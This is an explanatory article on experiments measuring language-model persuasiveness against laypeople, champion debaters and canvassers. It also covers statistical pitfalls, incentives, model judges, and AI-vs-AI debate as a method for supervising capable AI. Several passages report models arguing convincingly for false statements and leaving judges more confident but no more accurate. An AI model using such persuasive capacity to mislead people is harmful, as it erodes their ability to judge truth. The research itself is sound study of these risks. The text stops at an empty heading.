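# How persuasive language models are in controlled debate experiments, and whether incentives or bribes change the result

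## How do experiments measure whether an AI changed someone's mind?

A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes replies to what a person types. Over the past few years, social scientists have run experiments on how well these models persuade people, mostly on political questions. Much of the interest comes from a worry that whoever controls the most persuasive model will gain an advantage in elections, lobbying and fundraising. As in medical trials, researchers randomly choose who gets the treatment, here a conversation with a model, and compare those people with people who did not get it. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults.

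### The parts of an experiment

The persuader is the person or AI system trying to change someone's view, and the persuadee is the participant whose view or choice the researchers measure. The two are usually strangers who communicate by text.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured people's agreement with a policy stance before and after a conversation. They recruited these participants, called persuadees, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in online research. Each persuadee rated their agreement on three scales from 0 to 100, and the mean of the three was the starting score. Software then randomly assigned them to talk to an AI persuader, a human persuader who was logged in and waiting, or an AI that discussed only a neutral topic. The conversation lasted two to ten turns, each consisting of one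 message from the persuadee and one reply. Afterwards, the persuadee answered the same three items again. The researchers did not tell persuadees whether their partner was human, and they disabled copying and pasting so that human persuaders could not paste in text written by an AI. They also preregistered the study, which means they publicly recorded their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data.

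Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, including in ways that nobody measured. If the groups differ afterwards by more than chance would produce, the conversations are the likely cause. This inference is weaker when people drop out. If persuadees who hate being argued with quit before the second rating, those who remain in that group are easier to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between 3.5% and 5.0% of matched persuadees in each of their four studies, and in two the rate differed between groups. They recalculated the comparison under worst-case assumptions about who had left, and the AI's lead over humans stayed above zero.

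### Why a before-and-after change is not enough

If persuadees move ten points towards the AI's position, some of that movement may have nothing to do with the AI's arguments. People often give different numbers when they answer the same question twice, and those whose first answer was unusually extreme tend to give a more moderate one the second time. Statisticians call this tendency regression to the mean, and *Problems in the reporting of acne clinical trials* criticizes a trial of two skin treatments for not accounting for it. Spending ten minutes thinking about an issue can also shift people's opinions, whoever they are chatting with.

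In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, Havin and Kleinman (2025) asked 200 participants five divisive yes-or-no questions about Israeli policy, in Hebrew. Participants then either read paragraphs or chatted on Telegram, with a human or a GPT-4 bot, and answered again. Between 18% and 24% of answers changed in each of the four conditions. The researchers took this as evidence of persuasion because the confidence intervals excluded zero. But a share of changed answers cannot fall below zero, and some people will change their answer to a divisive question just because they are asked twice. Since every group faced an attempt at persuasion, the experiment cannot show how many answers would have changed without one. Havin and Kleinman can partly answer this objection, because participants changed their answers more often when their partner had disagreed with them at the start, which re-asking alone would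 not explain.

Experiments usually use an active control, in which people have a similar conversation on an unrelated subject. A control group that has no conversation is weaker, because it accounts for drift between two ratings but not for any effect of simply having chatted with a machine. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, used this weaker kind, with 164 people who never talked to an AI. The difference was particularly important for *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026). Six of its twelve discussion topics were about how AI chatbots should behave, and a few minutes with a chatbot might well change someone's opinion of chatbots, so its control group talked to a chatbot about travel.

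A control group helps only if researchers compare the other groups with it directly. Testing each group against its own starting point, and calling the AI persuasive if its group changed "significantly" and the control group did not, can produce false positives. Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, showed that this can happen up to 50% of the time with two groups and 75% with three, compared with the conventional limit of 5%. Suppose every group shifts by the same amount, just enough that each test has an even chance of being significant. With two groups, the chance that only one test is significant is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.5. With three, the chance that the results differ is 1 − 2 × 0.5³, or 0.75.

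Hewitt and colleagues, for example, found that people's opinions were more spread out after they discussed policy with a chatbot than before. The change was significant (p < 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce a change at least that large less than 1% of the time), but the difference from the travel group was not (p = 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05). They reported both results. A reader who saw only the first would have concluded that chatbots polarise people, which the experiment neither established nor ruled out.

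### A worked example

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers recruit 3,000 participants, randomly assign 1,000 to each of three groups, and ask how strongly they agree that cities should charge drivers to enter the centre.

| Group | Mean agreement before | Mean agreement after | Change | Persuasive impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI persuader | 46 | 60 | +14 | 11 pp |
| Human persuader | 46 | 54 | +8 | 5 pp |
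| Active control | 46 | 49 | +3 | – |

Persuasive impact is the average shift in agreement on a 0–100 scale minus the control group's average shift, measured in percentage points (pp). The control group heard no argument, but its average agreement still rose by 3 points, so the AI's impact was 11 points (14 − 3) and the human's was 5 (8 − 3).

Subtracting the control group's 3-point change leaves the AI's advantage over the human at 6 points, because it lowers both results equally. But it raises the ratio of the AI's effect to the human's from 1.75 on the raw changes to 2.2 on persuasive impact. Claims such as "twice as persuasive" therefore depend heavily on the control group, and they can look dramatic when the human effect is small.

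A different 3,000 people would have given a slightly different answer, and the confidence interval is a measure of that variation. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 23 points, the 95% interval for the AI's advantage might run from 4 to 8 points. If researchers repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals they computed would contain the true average advantage. Zero lies well outside this interval, so chance differences between the groups are a poor explanation for the result. With 250 people per group, the interval would be twice as wide, roughly 2 to 10 points. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a review of research on how people interpret statistics, reports that a high proportion of people overstate the certainty that the interval contains the true value. The interval also accounts only for chance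 variation. If paid survey-takers are easier to persuade than other people, recruiting more of them will narrow the interval without correcting that bias.

Real starting scores are never perfectly equal, and real persuaders hold more than one conversation, so researchers fit a statistical model in place of subtracting by hand. The one that Hackenburg and colleagues used for attitudes has this form:

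final rating = starting rating + issue + group + number of earlier conversations + persuader + persuadee + chance

The "group" term, measured against the control, is the persuasive impact. The terms for the individual persuader and persuadee mainly affect the width of the interval. Each champion debater in the study held about 18 conversations, and we learn less about debaters in general from 18 conversations with one gifted debater than from 18 with different debaters. A model that ignored this would understate the uncertainty in the result.

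### What counts as being persuaded

The example measured a shift in attitude, which is the most common outcome measure. Attitude ratings work on questions that have no right answer, and they detect small changes. They do not show whether the person will still hold the new view next month, and some persuadees may change their rating out of politeness. An active control does not fully correct for this, because people in that group never heard which way anyone wanted them to move. Ratings can also be a poor guide to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type and found essentially no correlation between how much each raised support for a petition and how much it raised signing (r = 0.05).

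When a question has a correct answer, researchers can use a compliance rate, the share of a persuadee's final answers that match what the persuader was told to argue for. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used this measure in a two-option quiz, with persuaders told to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. This lets researchers see whether persuasion left people better or worse informed. But a raw compliance rate includes answers that the persuadee would have given anyway. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right, so a persuader with no influence would still score about 70% when arguing for correct answers and about 30% when arguing for wrong ones. A compliance rate also misses people who went from certain to doubtful but kept their answer, which is one reason to collect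 confidence ratings as well.

Spectators decide who wins a debate. They may vote for whoever argued better, or vote on the motion before and after the debate, in which case the side that gained more votes wins. Both methods compare the two sides, so one side wins even if hardly anyone changed their mind. A spectator can also admire a speaker's performance while rejecting the conclusion.

The last kind of outcome is an action that takes money or effort, such as donating or signing a petition. In the fourth of the expert experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave persuadees a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. In the petition experiments, a signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. Politeness is a less likely explanation when agreeing takes money or effort, although £1 is a small sum. But an action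 doesn't prove that someone changed their mind either. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion affected signing and giving mainly among people who already supported the cause, and attitudes mainly among people who did not. Getting a sympathiser to act is a form of influence, but a donation total doesn't distinguish it from converting an opponent.

### Message, conversation and debate

The format of the encounter varies too. In the simplest version the persuadee reads a single written message. Researchers can control exactly what everyone sees, but the persuader never learns what the reader objects to. In a private conversation the persuadee talks back and the persuader can respond. In a debate before a third party, the persuadee is a spectator who listens to both sides and may never speak. (The word "debate" can mislead. Salvi and colleagues' 2025 debate trial with GPT-4 measured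 the agreement of the people doing the debating.)

Results from experiments that use a single written message may not hold for conversations, or the reverse. In their 2025 study of political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues compared a 200-word message with a conversation. The conversation moved people 2.94 points further with GPT-4o and 3.60 points further with GPT-4.5, gains of 41% and 52%, which implies that the message alone moved them roughly 7 points. Havin and Kleinman found no significant difference between reading and chatting, but they had only 50 participants per condition and no control group, so the larger study deserves more weight. The cause of the difference it found is still uncertain, because the conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, which let participants reply but probably also gave them much more text to read.

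A persuader who does well in private conversation could do much worse in a debate, where spectators hear the best reply to each argument. In private, the only opposition comes from the person being persuaded, who may know little about the subject.

### Where money enters

Researchers describe many of these experiments as involving "incentives". The word covers at least six arrangements, and we learn little about the others by changing one.

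| Arrangement | Who gets it | Question it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for taking part | Persuadees and human persuaders | Would people who are not being paid to pay attention respond the same way? |
| Bonus for persuading | Human persuaders | Do humans lose to AI because they are not trying? |
| Bonus for correct answers | Persuadees | Are people harder to mislead when a mistake costs them money? |
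| Promised reward | The model, in words only | Does telling a model that it will earn a tip improve its arguments? |
| Training reward | Nobody; it is a score | How persuasive can a model become if developers train it for that? |
| Side payment | Persuadees, from the persuader | Can money win agreement where argument fails? |

When a paper reports that AI beat "incentivized humans", the human persuaders were the ones offered money. In the expert experiments, some persuaders earned hourly pay plus a bonus for each conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI. The incentivised quiz paid persuaders for compliance and quiz takers for accuracy, so their interests conflicted when the persuader was deceptive. Persuadees in the 2025 political study, by contrast, received a fixed fee and could leave after two turns without losing it.

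In reinforcement learning, a standard training method, the reward is a score rather than money. A program scores the model's outputs and adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, trained models this way to persuade and report significant gains even for small ones. Hackenburg and colleagues, in the 2025 study, used a similar score to select replies without retraining the model that wrote them. They built a second model to predict how far a reply would shift the persuadee's belief, had the persuader draft at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and sent the one with the highest prediction. Neither procedure shows what happens when someone types "I'll tip you £200" into the prompt, because a promised reward changes only the text the model reads, not the model or how its replies are selected.

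If a persuader can make side payments to the persuadee, the persuadee's action does not by itself show that they changed their mind. Someone offered £5 for a signature may take the money and sign without believing anything new, so an experiment that allows such offers has to measure belief separately from action. The £1 in the donation experiment was not a side payment, because the persuadee received it from the researchers and could keep it after refusing to donate.

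## Do language models win debates against people?

The best-known experiment appears in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, which Salvi and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in May 2025. In it, 900 people in the United States debated social and political issues online against either another participant or GPT-4, a now-old model that OpenAI released in 2023. GPT-4 beat the human opponents when it had personal information about the person it was debating. Without it, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Later experiments used newer models and better human debaters, but they also changed what counts as winning, so their results don't form a simple trend.

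### GPT-4 against other participants

Salvi and colleagues varied three things in a 2 × 2 × 3 design: whether the opponent was a human or GPT-4, whether the opponent received personal data about the participant, and whether the topic was one on which people hold weak, moderate or strong views. The personal data were basic facts such as age and political affiliation, and eWeek's *'Fascinating and Terrifying'* notes that human opponents also received them in some debates. The debates followed a simplified academic format, according to EPFL's *AI's new power of persuasion*, a Swiss university's news item about an earlier version of the study with 820 people. Each side wrote an opening argument, a rebuttal and a conclusion, and participants rated their agreement with the proposition before and after the debate.

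The odds that participants agreed more with their opponent after the debate were 81.2% higher against GPT-4 with the personal data than against a human. Without the data, GPT-4 did not differ significantly from humans, a result also reported in *Scientists demonstrate that "AI's superhuman persuasiveness is already a reality"* (Dolan, 2025).

The 81.2% is easy to misread, because odds are not probabilities. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Suppose we compare a debate against GPT-4 with a debate against a human, and ignore ties. If the two opponents were equally persuasive, GPT-4 would come out ahead half the time, and its odds would be 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. Raising those odds by 81.2% gives 1.812, which converts back to a probability like this:

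probability = odds / (1 + odds) = 1.812 / 2.812 = 0.644

GPT-4 with personal data was the more persuasive opponent in 64.4% of the comparisons that had a winner, 14.4 percentage points above an even chance. If its *probability* of winning had been 81% higher than an even chance, it would have won about 91% of the time. Scimex's press summary, *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?*, correctly says in one place that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64% of the time, but elsewhere describes it as 64.4% more persuasive, which is a different claim.

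The 64.4% figure is the share of untied comparisons in which GPT-4 was more persuasive than a human, not the share of its opponents whose minds it changed. If 40 of every 100 comparisons were ties, GPT-4 would have been ahead in about 39 and behind in about 21. GPT-4 and the human persuaders debated separate groups of participants, not each other, and the researchers compared the outcomes. Everyone in the experiment debated someone, so there was no control group, and the odds don't show how many points either kind of opponent shifted participants' agreement.

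With 900 people spread over twelve combinations, the experiment could easily have missed a modest advantage, so the result without personal data does not show that GPT-4 and humans were equally persuasive. To test whether personal data made GPT-4 more persuasive, we need to compare GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it. Inferring an effect from the fact that GPT-4 beat humans significantly only when it had the data is the mistake that Bland and Altman warned about.

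### Llama 3.1 against experienced debaters

The human opponents in that experiment were ordinary participants, and most people have little practice at debating. In *This House Debates AI*, Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) instead tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, against 20 experienced debaters. The 100 debates were Oxford-style, with one side arguing for a motion and the other against it, and each had six turns. Five people rated each debate without knowing who the debaters were, naming a winner and scoring eleven aspects of quality from 0 to 100.

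Llama won 51.2% of the time, presumably 256 of the 500 individual verdicts, since 51.2% of 100 debates is not a whole number. If those verdicts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 47% to 56%. The real uncertainty is larger, because five raters judged each debate and the same 20 humans appeared repeatedly. The experiment found no clear difference between the model and the human debaters as a group.

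Llama won half the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters, but the ranking used a mean performance score rather than wins. Each human took part in only about five debates on average, so one or two bad ones could lower a debater's rank by several places. Some people may therefore have finished above or below Llama by luck.

The raters scored Llama higher than the humans on presentation, including clarity, confidence and formality, and about the same on most measures of substance, including convincingness, evidence and originality. A more recent comparison found a similar division. In *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026), 120 judges from university debate teams read unlabelled debates and rated how clearly each one appealed to values, on a scale from 1 to 7. Debates written by GPT-5.4 averaged 6.01 and human debates 5.77. But when asked which of two debates kept better to a central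 value, the judges chose the human one in 74% of the comparisons that included one. Each debate came entirely from a single source, so no model debated a person.

Removing the labels may not have fully hidden where the debates came from. The same judges gave human debates 6.42 out of 7 for resembling human debate, while GPT-5.4, the closest model, got 5.09. This could have affected the other ratings, because *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2026) reports that people are more critical of arguments when they know or suspect that an AI is involved. If so, a model will get higher ratings from readers who don't realise it is an AI than from readers who spot it or see a label, and one group's ratings will be a biased estimate of the other's.

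### Winning a debate and changing minds

None of these ratings measures how much a debate changed anyone's opinion. A rater may name a winner without changing their mind, because they had heard the winning arguments before or care most about something neither side raised.

Harish Natarajan, a champion debater, clearly won a public debate against Project Debater, an earlier system built by IBM, under the usual rule of comparing the audience's votes before and after. *Gradual disempowerment from AI in competitive debating*, a forum post by a debater and judge, reports that the share of spectators who backed the machine's position fell from 79% to 62%, while Natarajan's share rose from 13% to 30%. The audience favored the machine on a different measure, with 58% saying it had given them more enriching content and 20% saying Natarajan had.

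That rule, however, gave Natarajan more room to gain. Before the debate, 79 of every 100 spectators already supported the machine's side, so it could win over at most 21 more, while Natarajan could win over 87. Some spectators might well have moved away from the majority view whoever was speaking, and without a control group we can't tell how much of the 17-point swing was due to him.

Belluzzo and colleagues asked their raters for their opinions before and after each debate. Opinions tended to shift towards the side the rater had named as the winner, whether that side was Llama or a human. This could be because good arguments changed raters' minds, because raters who were already coming to agree with a side judged its debater more favourably, or because raters adjusted their opinions to match the winner they had named. The correlation can't separate these explanations because the raters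 chose the winners themselves, rather than having winners assigned at random.

Combining results across studies is risky because they measure persuasion differently. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only seven studies that met its criteria, and their measures included attitude change, intentions, compliance and how effective people thought a message was. An AI that writes clearly and confidently could score very well on perceived effectiveness without changing anyone's attitude.

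### What changes when people hear both sides

AI was more persuasive than elite debaters in private conversations, but it might have changed people's minds less if a good opponent had been arguing against it. Debates between two AIs help show how an opponent affects persuasion.

Researchers usually run debates between AIs to test a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers, and a human or weaker model decides which is right. The method relies on the assumption that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. In an early test, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) found that when the debaters were people, human judges benefited from hearing a second, equally well-informed debater argue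 the other side. The AI debaters of the time performed poorly. Judges gave them 1.6 out of 5 for engaging with their opponents' arguments, compared with 2.5 for humans, and 35% of the material the AIs quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for humans.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tried again with two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, on scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. In each debate, the two copies defended opposite statements for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Both copies wrote at the same time, so neither got to answer the other's last argument. Judges recruited through Prolific chose the statement they believed, read the debate and chose again.

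One pair of statements concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned it, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the government funded exploratory research and then decided it was not viable. The copy of the model defending the false statement argued that a country can't ban something that doesn't functionally exist. Someone who read only that argument might well find it sensible, but readers of the debate also learned from the other copy that Concorde, a supersonic passenger jet, entered commercial service in 1976.

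A separate group of judges chatted with a single copy, which defended either the true or the false statement and answered their questions. The results looked quite different:

| | Read a debate | Heard one advocate |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 92 | 80 |
| Correct before | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Correct after | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
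| Mean confidence before and after (0–100) | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

The single advocate changed the answers of 34 of 80 judges (43%), compared with 23 of 92 (25%) for the debate. But its judges switched from wrong to right and from right to wrong in almost equal numbers, as we would expect if the model could argue about as well for a false statement as for a true one. They ended up no more accurate but considerably more confident. Most of the changes after the debate were corrections.

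The improvement in judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant (p = 0.028, after a correction for the number of tests). Accuracy started below the 50% expected from guessing because the researchers had balanced the sample so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody has ever built a supersonic aircraft, and had written the false statements to fit those beliefs. This low start means that some of the improvement could come from judges guessing again, but that seems unlikely to explain all of it. If the 23 judges who changed their answers had switched at random, we would expect about 14 corrections and 9 new errors, rather than 19 and 4.

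Getting 53 answers right out of 92 is not clearly better than guessing, but Carro and colleagues had two more groups read debates and answer again before discussing them with others. With those groups included, 157 of 324 judges (48.5%) were right before reading and 190 (58.6%) were right afterwards. The gain is 10 points rather than the headline 16, but the final accuracy is clearly above chance. About four in ten judges still believed the false statement after a capable model had argued against it.

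The evidence that a debate is better than a single advocate is weaker. One group improved significantly and the other didn't, but that doesn't show that the two groups differed significantly from each other. I calculate from the published counts that the debate group's final accuracy was 9 points higher, with a 95% interval from about −6 to 24. Its improvement was 19 points larger, with an interval from about 2 to 36, and this comparison allows for the groups' different starting points. The groups also differed in other ways. One read a transcript and was paid an average of £16.93 an hour, while the other had a conversation and was paid an average of £11.48. I expect the advantage of hearing both sides to hold up in a larger experiment, but this one isn't enough to establish it.

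Copies of the same model argued both sides of these debates, so the results can't show whether an AI argues better than a person. They do suggest that when an AI is the only persuader in a conversation, it succeeds partly because it faces no equally capable opponent.

### When the judge is a model

Many debate experiments use a language model as the judge, mainly because its verdicts are cheap. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 decisions by people and more than 75,000 by models, and their results show why model judges can't replace human ones. Human judges became more accurate, but on the same set of debates the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall was not quite significant. The larger models' training data probably included many of the facts,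 so they had less to learn from a debate than the human judges did.

*A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepDebater, a system for American competitive policy debate, in which teams build long cases out of quoted evidence. Groups of language-model agents search more than three million pieces of evidence, draft arguments and criticise one another's drafts. The researchers ran 20 simulated debates against cases that humans had written in advance, and Google's Gemini picked the winners from the transcripts. DeepDebater won 17 (85%). With so few debates, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from about 62% to 97%.

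Roush and colleagues then gave the same transcripts to two other models. DeepDebater's win rate was 80% with Claude as judge and 83% with GPT-4.1 (20 single verdicts can't produce 83%, so it may be an average over repeated runs). This shows that the result doesn't depend on one model's preferences, but models trained on similar text may share preferences that people lack, such as a liking for dense evidence, which Gemini often praised in its written decisions. Five experienced debate coaches rated three extracts from each source, and gave the system's arguments 4.32 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.65 for human ones, but they didn't decide who won a debate. The paper's title includes the word "superpersuasive", but the experiments did not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

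A model judge may also have settled on an answer before the debate begins. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) had four models debate 145 moral dilemmas and other questions of opinion, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. Each model first answered every question five times, and its most common answer counted as its prior belief. Models won more often when they defended that answer than when they opposed it. But when a second judge, GPT-5-chat, compared individual arguments, it rated those that went against the model's prior belief as clearer and more relevant.

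The researchers suggest that arguing against a belief may produce more elaborate arguments, as lying sometimes does in people. A simpler explanation is that debaters defending their own prior beliefs may win more often because the judge already agrees with them, not because they argue more persuasively. Across repeated debates on the same question, Haiku, the judge, chose the same side about 85% of the time, regardless of which models were arguing and which of them defended that side. If language models tend to give similar answers to moral questions, a debater defending its own prior belief will often be defending the judge's as well.

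When the debaters took turns, Haiku also favoured the second speaker in almost every pairing of models. Swapping the speaking order can correct for this bias, but a model's verdicts still don't measure human opinion. Carro and colleagues list the lack of human judges as the study's first limitation. A fixed model judge is still useful for comparing versions of a debating system during development, provided the winning version is later tested on people.

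## Can language models out-persuade skilled humans, and why?

In text conversations with strangers, recent language models changed people's political opinions more than champion debaters or professional canvassers did. The models' lead disappeared when researchers limited them to a debater's reply length and writing speed. Both results come from the first three of the expert experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues (the fourth measured donations). The paper was titled *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* in June 2026, and the November revision added "in text-based dialogue". The evidence supports only this narrower claim.

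### How the experiments worked

Each persuader argued for one of ten British policies: returning historic objects taken from other countries, abolishing the two-child benefit cap, allowing more immigrants, keeping the monarchy, legalising physician-assisted suicide, banning social media for under-16s, backing a peace deal in which Ukraine gives up territory, punishing peaceful protesters who block roads more harshly, protecting controversial speech at universities, and raising the state pension age. Each policy statement also included a drawback, so persuadees had read at least one objection before the conversation began. The statement on historic objects, for example, continued "even if UK museums lose exhibits and tourism income".

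The debaters chose these ten issues by voting for the ones they expected to argue most persuasively, and the researchers used the same issues for everyone. Any advantage from this selection would have gone to the debaters.

The researchers opened the platform for four hours a day. Persuadees assigned to a human persuader had to wait until one was free, so fewer of these matches went ahead, but they found that neither the missed matches nor the longer wait changed the AI's lead. The median conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. The control group talked to ChatGPT-4o.

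The AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers told them to focus on providing information, the approach that had worked best in the 2025 political study.

### The people the AI faced

The first human comparison group was 132 Prolific workers, recruited to be representative of the UK. Most earlier experiments had used similar people, but outperforming them is only weak evidence that a model can out-persuade skilled humans. The researchers therefore added three stronger groups and offered all of them cash prizes.

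The researchers selected one of these groups through a tournament. Over three weeks and four elimination rounds, 1,154 Prolific workers tried to persuade a separate pool of 2,634 people in 9,475 conversations. After each round, the researchers estimated how persuasive each entrant had been and let the best continue. They invited roughly the top tenth to the main experiment, and 87 took part.

Tournament entrants averaged about eight conversations each, so someone could have advanced by luck, by meeting a few people who were easy to persuade. But the main experiment tested the winners again on new persuadees, so earlier luck could not inflate their results. They still did considerably better than the random laypeople, though some of that difference may come from the winners' higher pay and three hours of practice rather than talent.

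The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Four were world champions and 11 continental champions. They learned the issues three weeks ahead, did an average of eight hours of paid research, and held about five practice conversations each. The 19 professional canvassers, who took part in the third experiment, came from a British fundraising firm and had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. They had a week to prepare.

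| Human persuaders | Number | Conversations | Persuasive impact (95% interval) | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 1,108 | 4.7 pp (3.3 to 6.1) | 8.2 pp (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 993 | 7.2 pp (5.8 to 8.7) | 5.6 pp (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 1,030 | 8.3 pp (6.8 to 9.7) | 4.6 pp (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 975 | 6.9 pp (5.4 to 8.5) | 5.9 pp (4.3 to 7.5) |

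The AI's own impact was about 12.9 points, calculated by adding a group's impact to the AI's lead over that group. The AI therefore moved people roughly 2.7 times as far as random laypeople did and 1.6 times as far as elite debaters did. It led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, and in nearly every subgroup of persuadees that the researchers examined.

The intervals for the three skilled groups overlap considerably, so their order is uncertain. Still, ordinary survey workers chosen by a three-week tournament came surprisingly close to champion debaters, within about a point, perhaps because none of the experts were doing quite the job they had trained for. Competitive debaters speak to judges, and canvassers usually meet people in person, so typing to an anonymous stranger uses only some of their skills. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians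 might do better, as might people whom the persuadee already knows and trusts.

The leads in the table compare each group with the AI's average over all three experiments. Random assignment only guarantees a fair comparison within one experiment, because persuadees were not randomly assigned to take part in October or May. Within the first experiment, the AI led the elite debaters by 6.0 points, compared with 4.6 in the table. The AI averaged 13.9 points over the first two experiments and 12.9 over all three, so it scored below 12.9 in the third, and its lead over the canvassers there was probably somewhat smaller than the 5.9 in the table. The researchers found no meaningful differences in the results between experiments, and a correction of this size would leave the AI ahead.

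### Could any individual beat the AI?

A group average could hide one exceptional persuader, so the researchers estimated a separate effect for each person in the first two experiments. This gave 318 estimates for 275 people, because 43 debaters took part twice. The highest estimate was 9.9 points, for a debater who had received coaching, compared with 13.9 for the AI.

This is less decisive than it sounds, because the statistical model pulled each person's estimate towards the average for their group. Someone with an excellent record over 18 conversations has probably been lucky as well as skilled, so an unadjusted estimate would exaggerate their ability. But with so few conversations per person, the adjustment is strong and will also hide some real talent.

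When the researchers repeated the analysis without the adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than the AI's in a one-sided test at the 5% level. If all the persuaders had been exactly as good as the AI, we would expect about 16 to pass by chance (5% of 318), so three is no evidence that anyone was better. Someone still could have been, because eighteen conversations are too few to identify one exceptional person with confidence.

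Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a new persuader drawn from any of these groups would have less than a 0.1% chance of outperforming the AI. That estimate assumes that ability within each group follows a bell curve. This seems reasonable for most people, but a curve fitted to a few dozen debaters is a poor guide to how common extraordinarily persuasive people are. The data do show that such people, if they exist, are rare even among champions.

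### Did it help debaters to study the AI?

Chess and Go players have learned from programs that beat them, and persuaders might do the same. For the second experiment, the researchers invited the elite debaters back and gave the 43 who returned a coaching tool. The debaters could use it to chat with the AI and read its instructions. They could also reread their own earlier conversations, see how far each one had moved the persuadee, and check what the AI would have written in their place at any point. After two four-hour sessions with the tool, they tried again to persuade people on the same issues.

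The debaters' messages grew by about 10 words (19%). They also made about 1.6 more fact-checkable claims per conversation (54%), which implies an increase from about three to between four and five. These are claims that someone could verify, such as the cost of a benefit or the result of a policy abroad.

After coaching, the debaters' persuasive impact rose by 1.0 point (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5), so the experiment did not establish that coaching helped. A 2.5-point gain would be useful, but much too small to catch the AI. The coached debaters' impact was 9.7 points, the highest of any human group, and the AI remained 4.1 points ahead (2.5 to 5.7).

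The AI's lead had been 6.0 points before coaching, so it shrank by 1.9. The debaters' improvement of 1.0 point accounts for about half of that, and the rest came from the AI doing slightly worse than in the first experiment. Every returning debater received coaching, so there was no uncoached comparison group, and some of the debaters' gain could have come from extra practice and preparation. The experiment gives little reason to think that eight hours of studying the AI helps an expert debater much.

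This doesn't show that people can't learn to persuade as the AI does. They may have learned what to do but been unable to type fast enough to do it.

### What happened when the AI had to slow down

In the first experiment, elite debaters averaged 54 words and about 95 seconds per reply. The AI averaged 294 words and began replying in under a second. At the debaters' pace, a 294-word reply would have taken more than eight minutes.

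To find out how much this mattered, the researchers added a constrained AI to the second experiment. They delayed each of its replies by a time that varied randomly around a target of 92 seconds, and told it to average about 51 words per message.

Getting the length right was awkward, because language models follow word limits only loosely. Some wrote too much and others too little. The researchers therefore corrected each model's target every day, using this formula:

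new target = (debaters' average − share collected × model's average so far) / (1 − share collected)

Suppose half of the conversations are complete and a model has averaged 60 words against a goal of 51. Its target for the second half is (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5, or 42 words, which would bring its overall average to 51. Individual messages could still be longer or shorter than a debater's, but the averages matched.

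Persuadees were as likely as before to hear good arguments, but in much smaller amounts. The constraint reduced the AI's impact by 4.2 points (2.8 to 5.5), and the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0. The interval for the latter (−1.7 to +1.6) rules out a lead close to the original.

This is the best evidence on why the AI won, because the researchers randomly assigned persuadees to the constrained or unconstrained AI. Writing about 51 words at a time, the constrained AI matched some of the world's best debaters, who had done about 16 hours of paid preparation. Coaching had lengthened the debaters' messages to about 61 words, which gave them slightly more room to argue.

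The platform may have made the human persuaders slower than they would be elsewhere. They could not paste text, and they could not type while waiting for the other person's reply. A campaign worker answering messages at a desk could paste in prepared paragraphs. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The 4.6-point lead over debaters was therefore measured against people who had to compose every word on the spot, and people with good prepared answers might do better.

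### What the constraint changed

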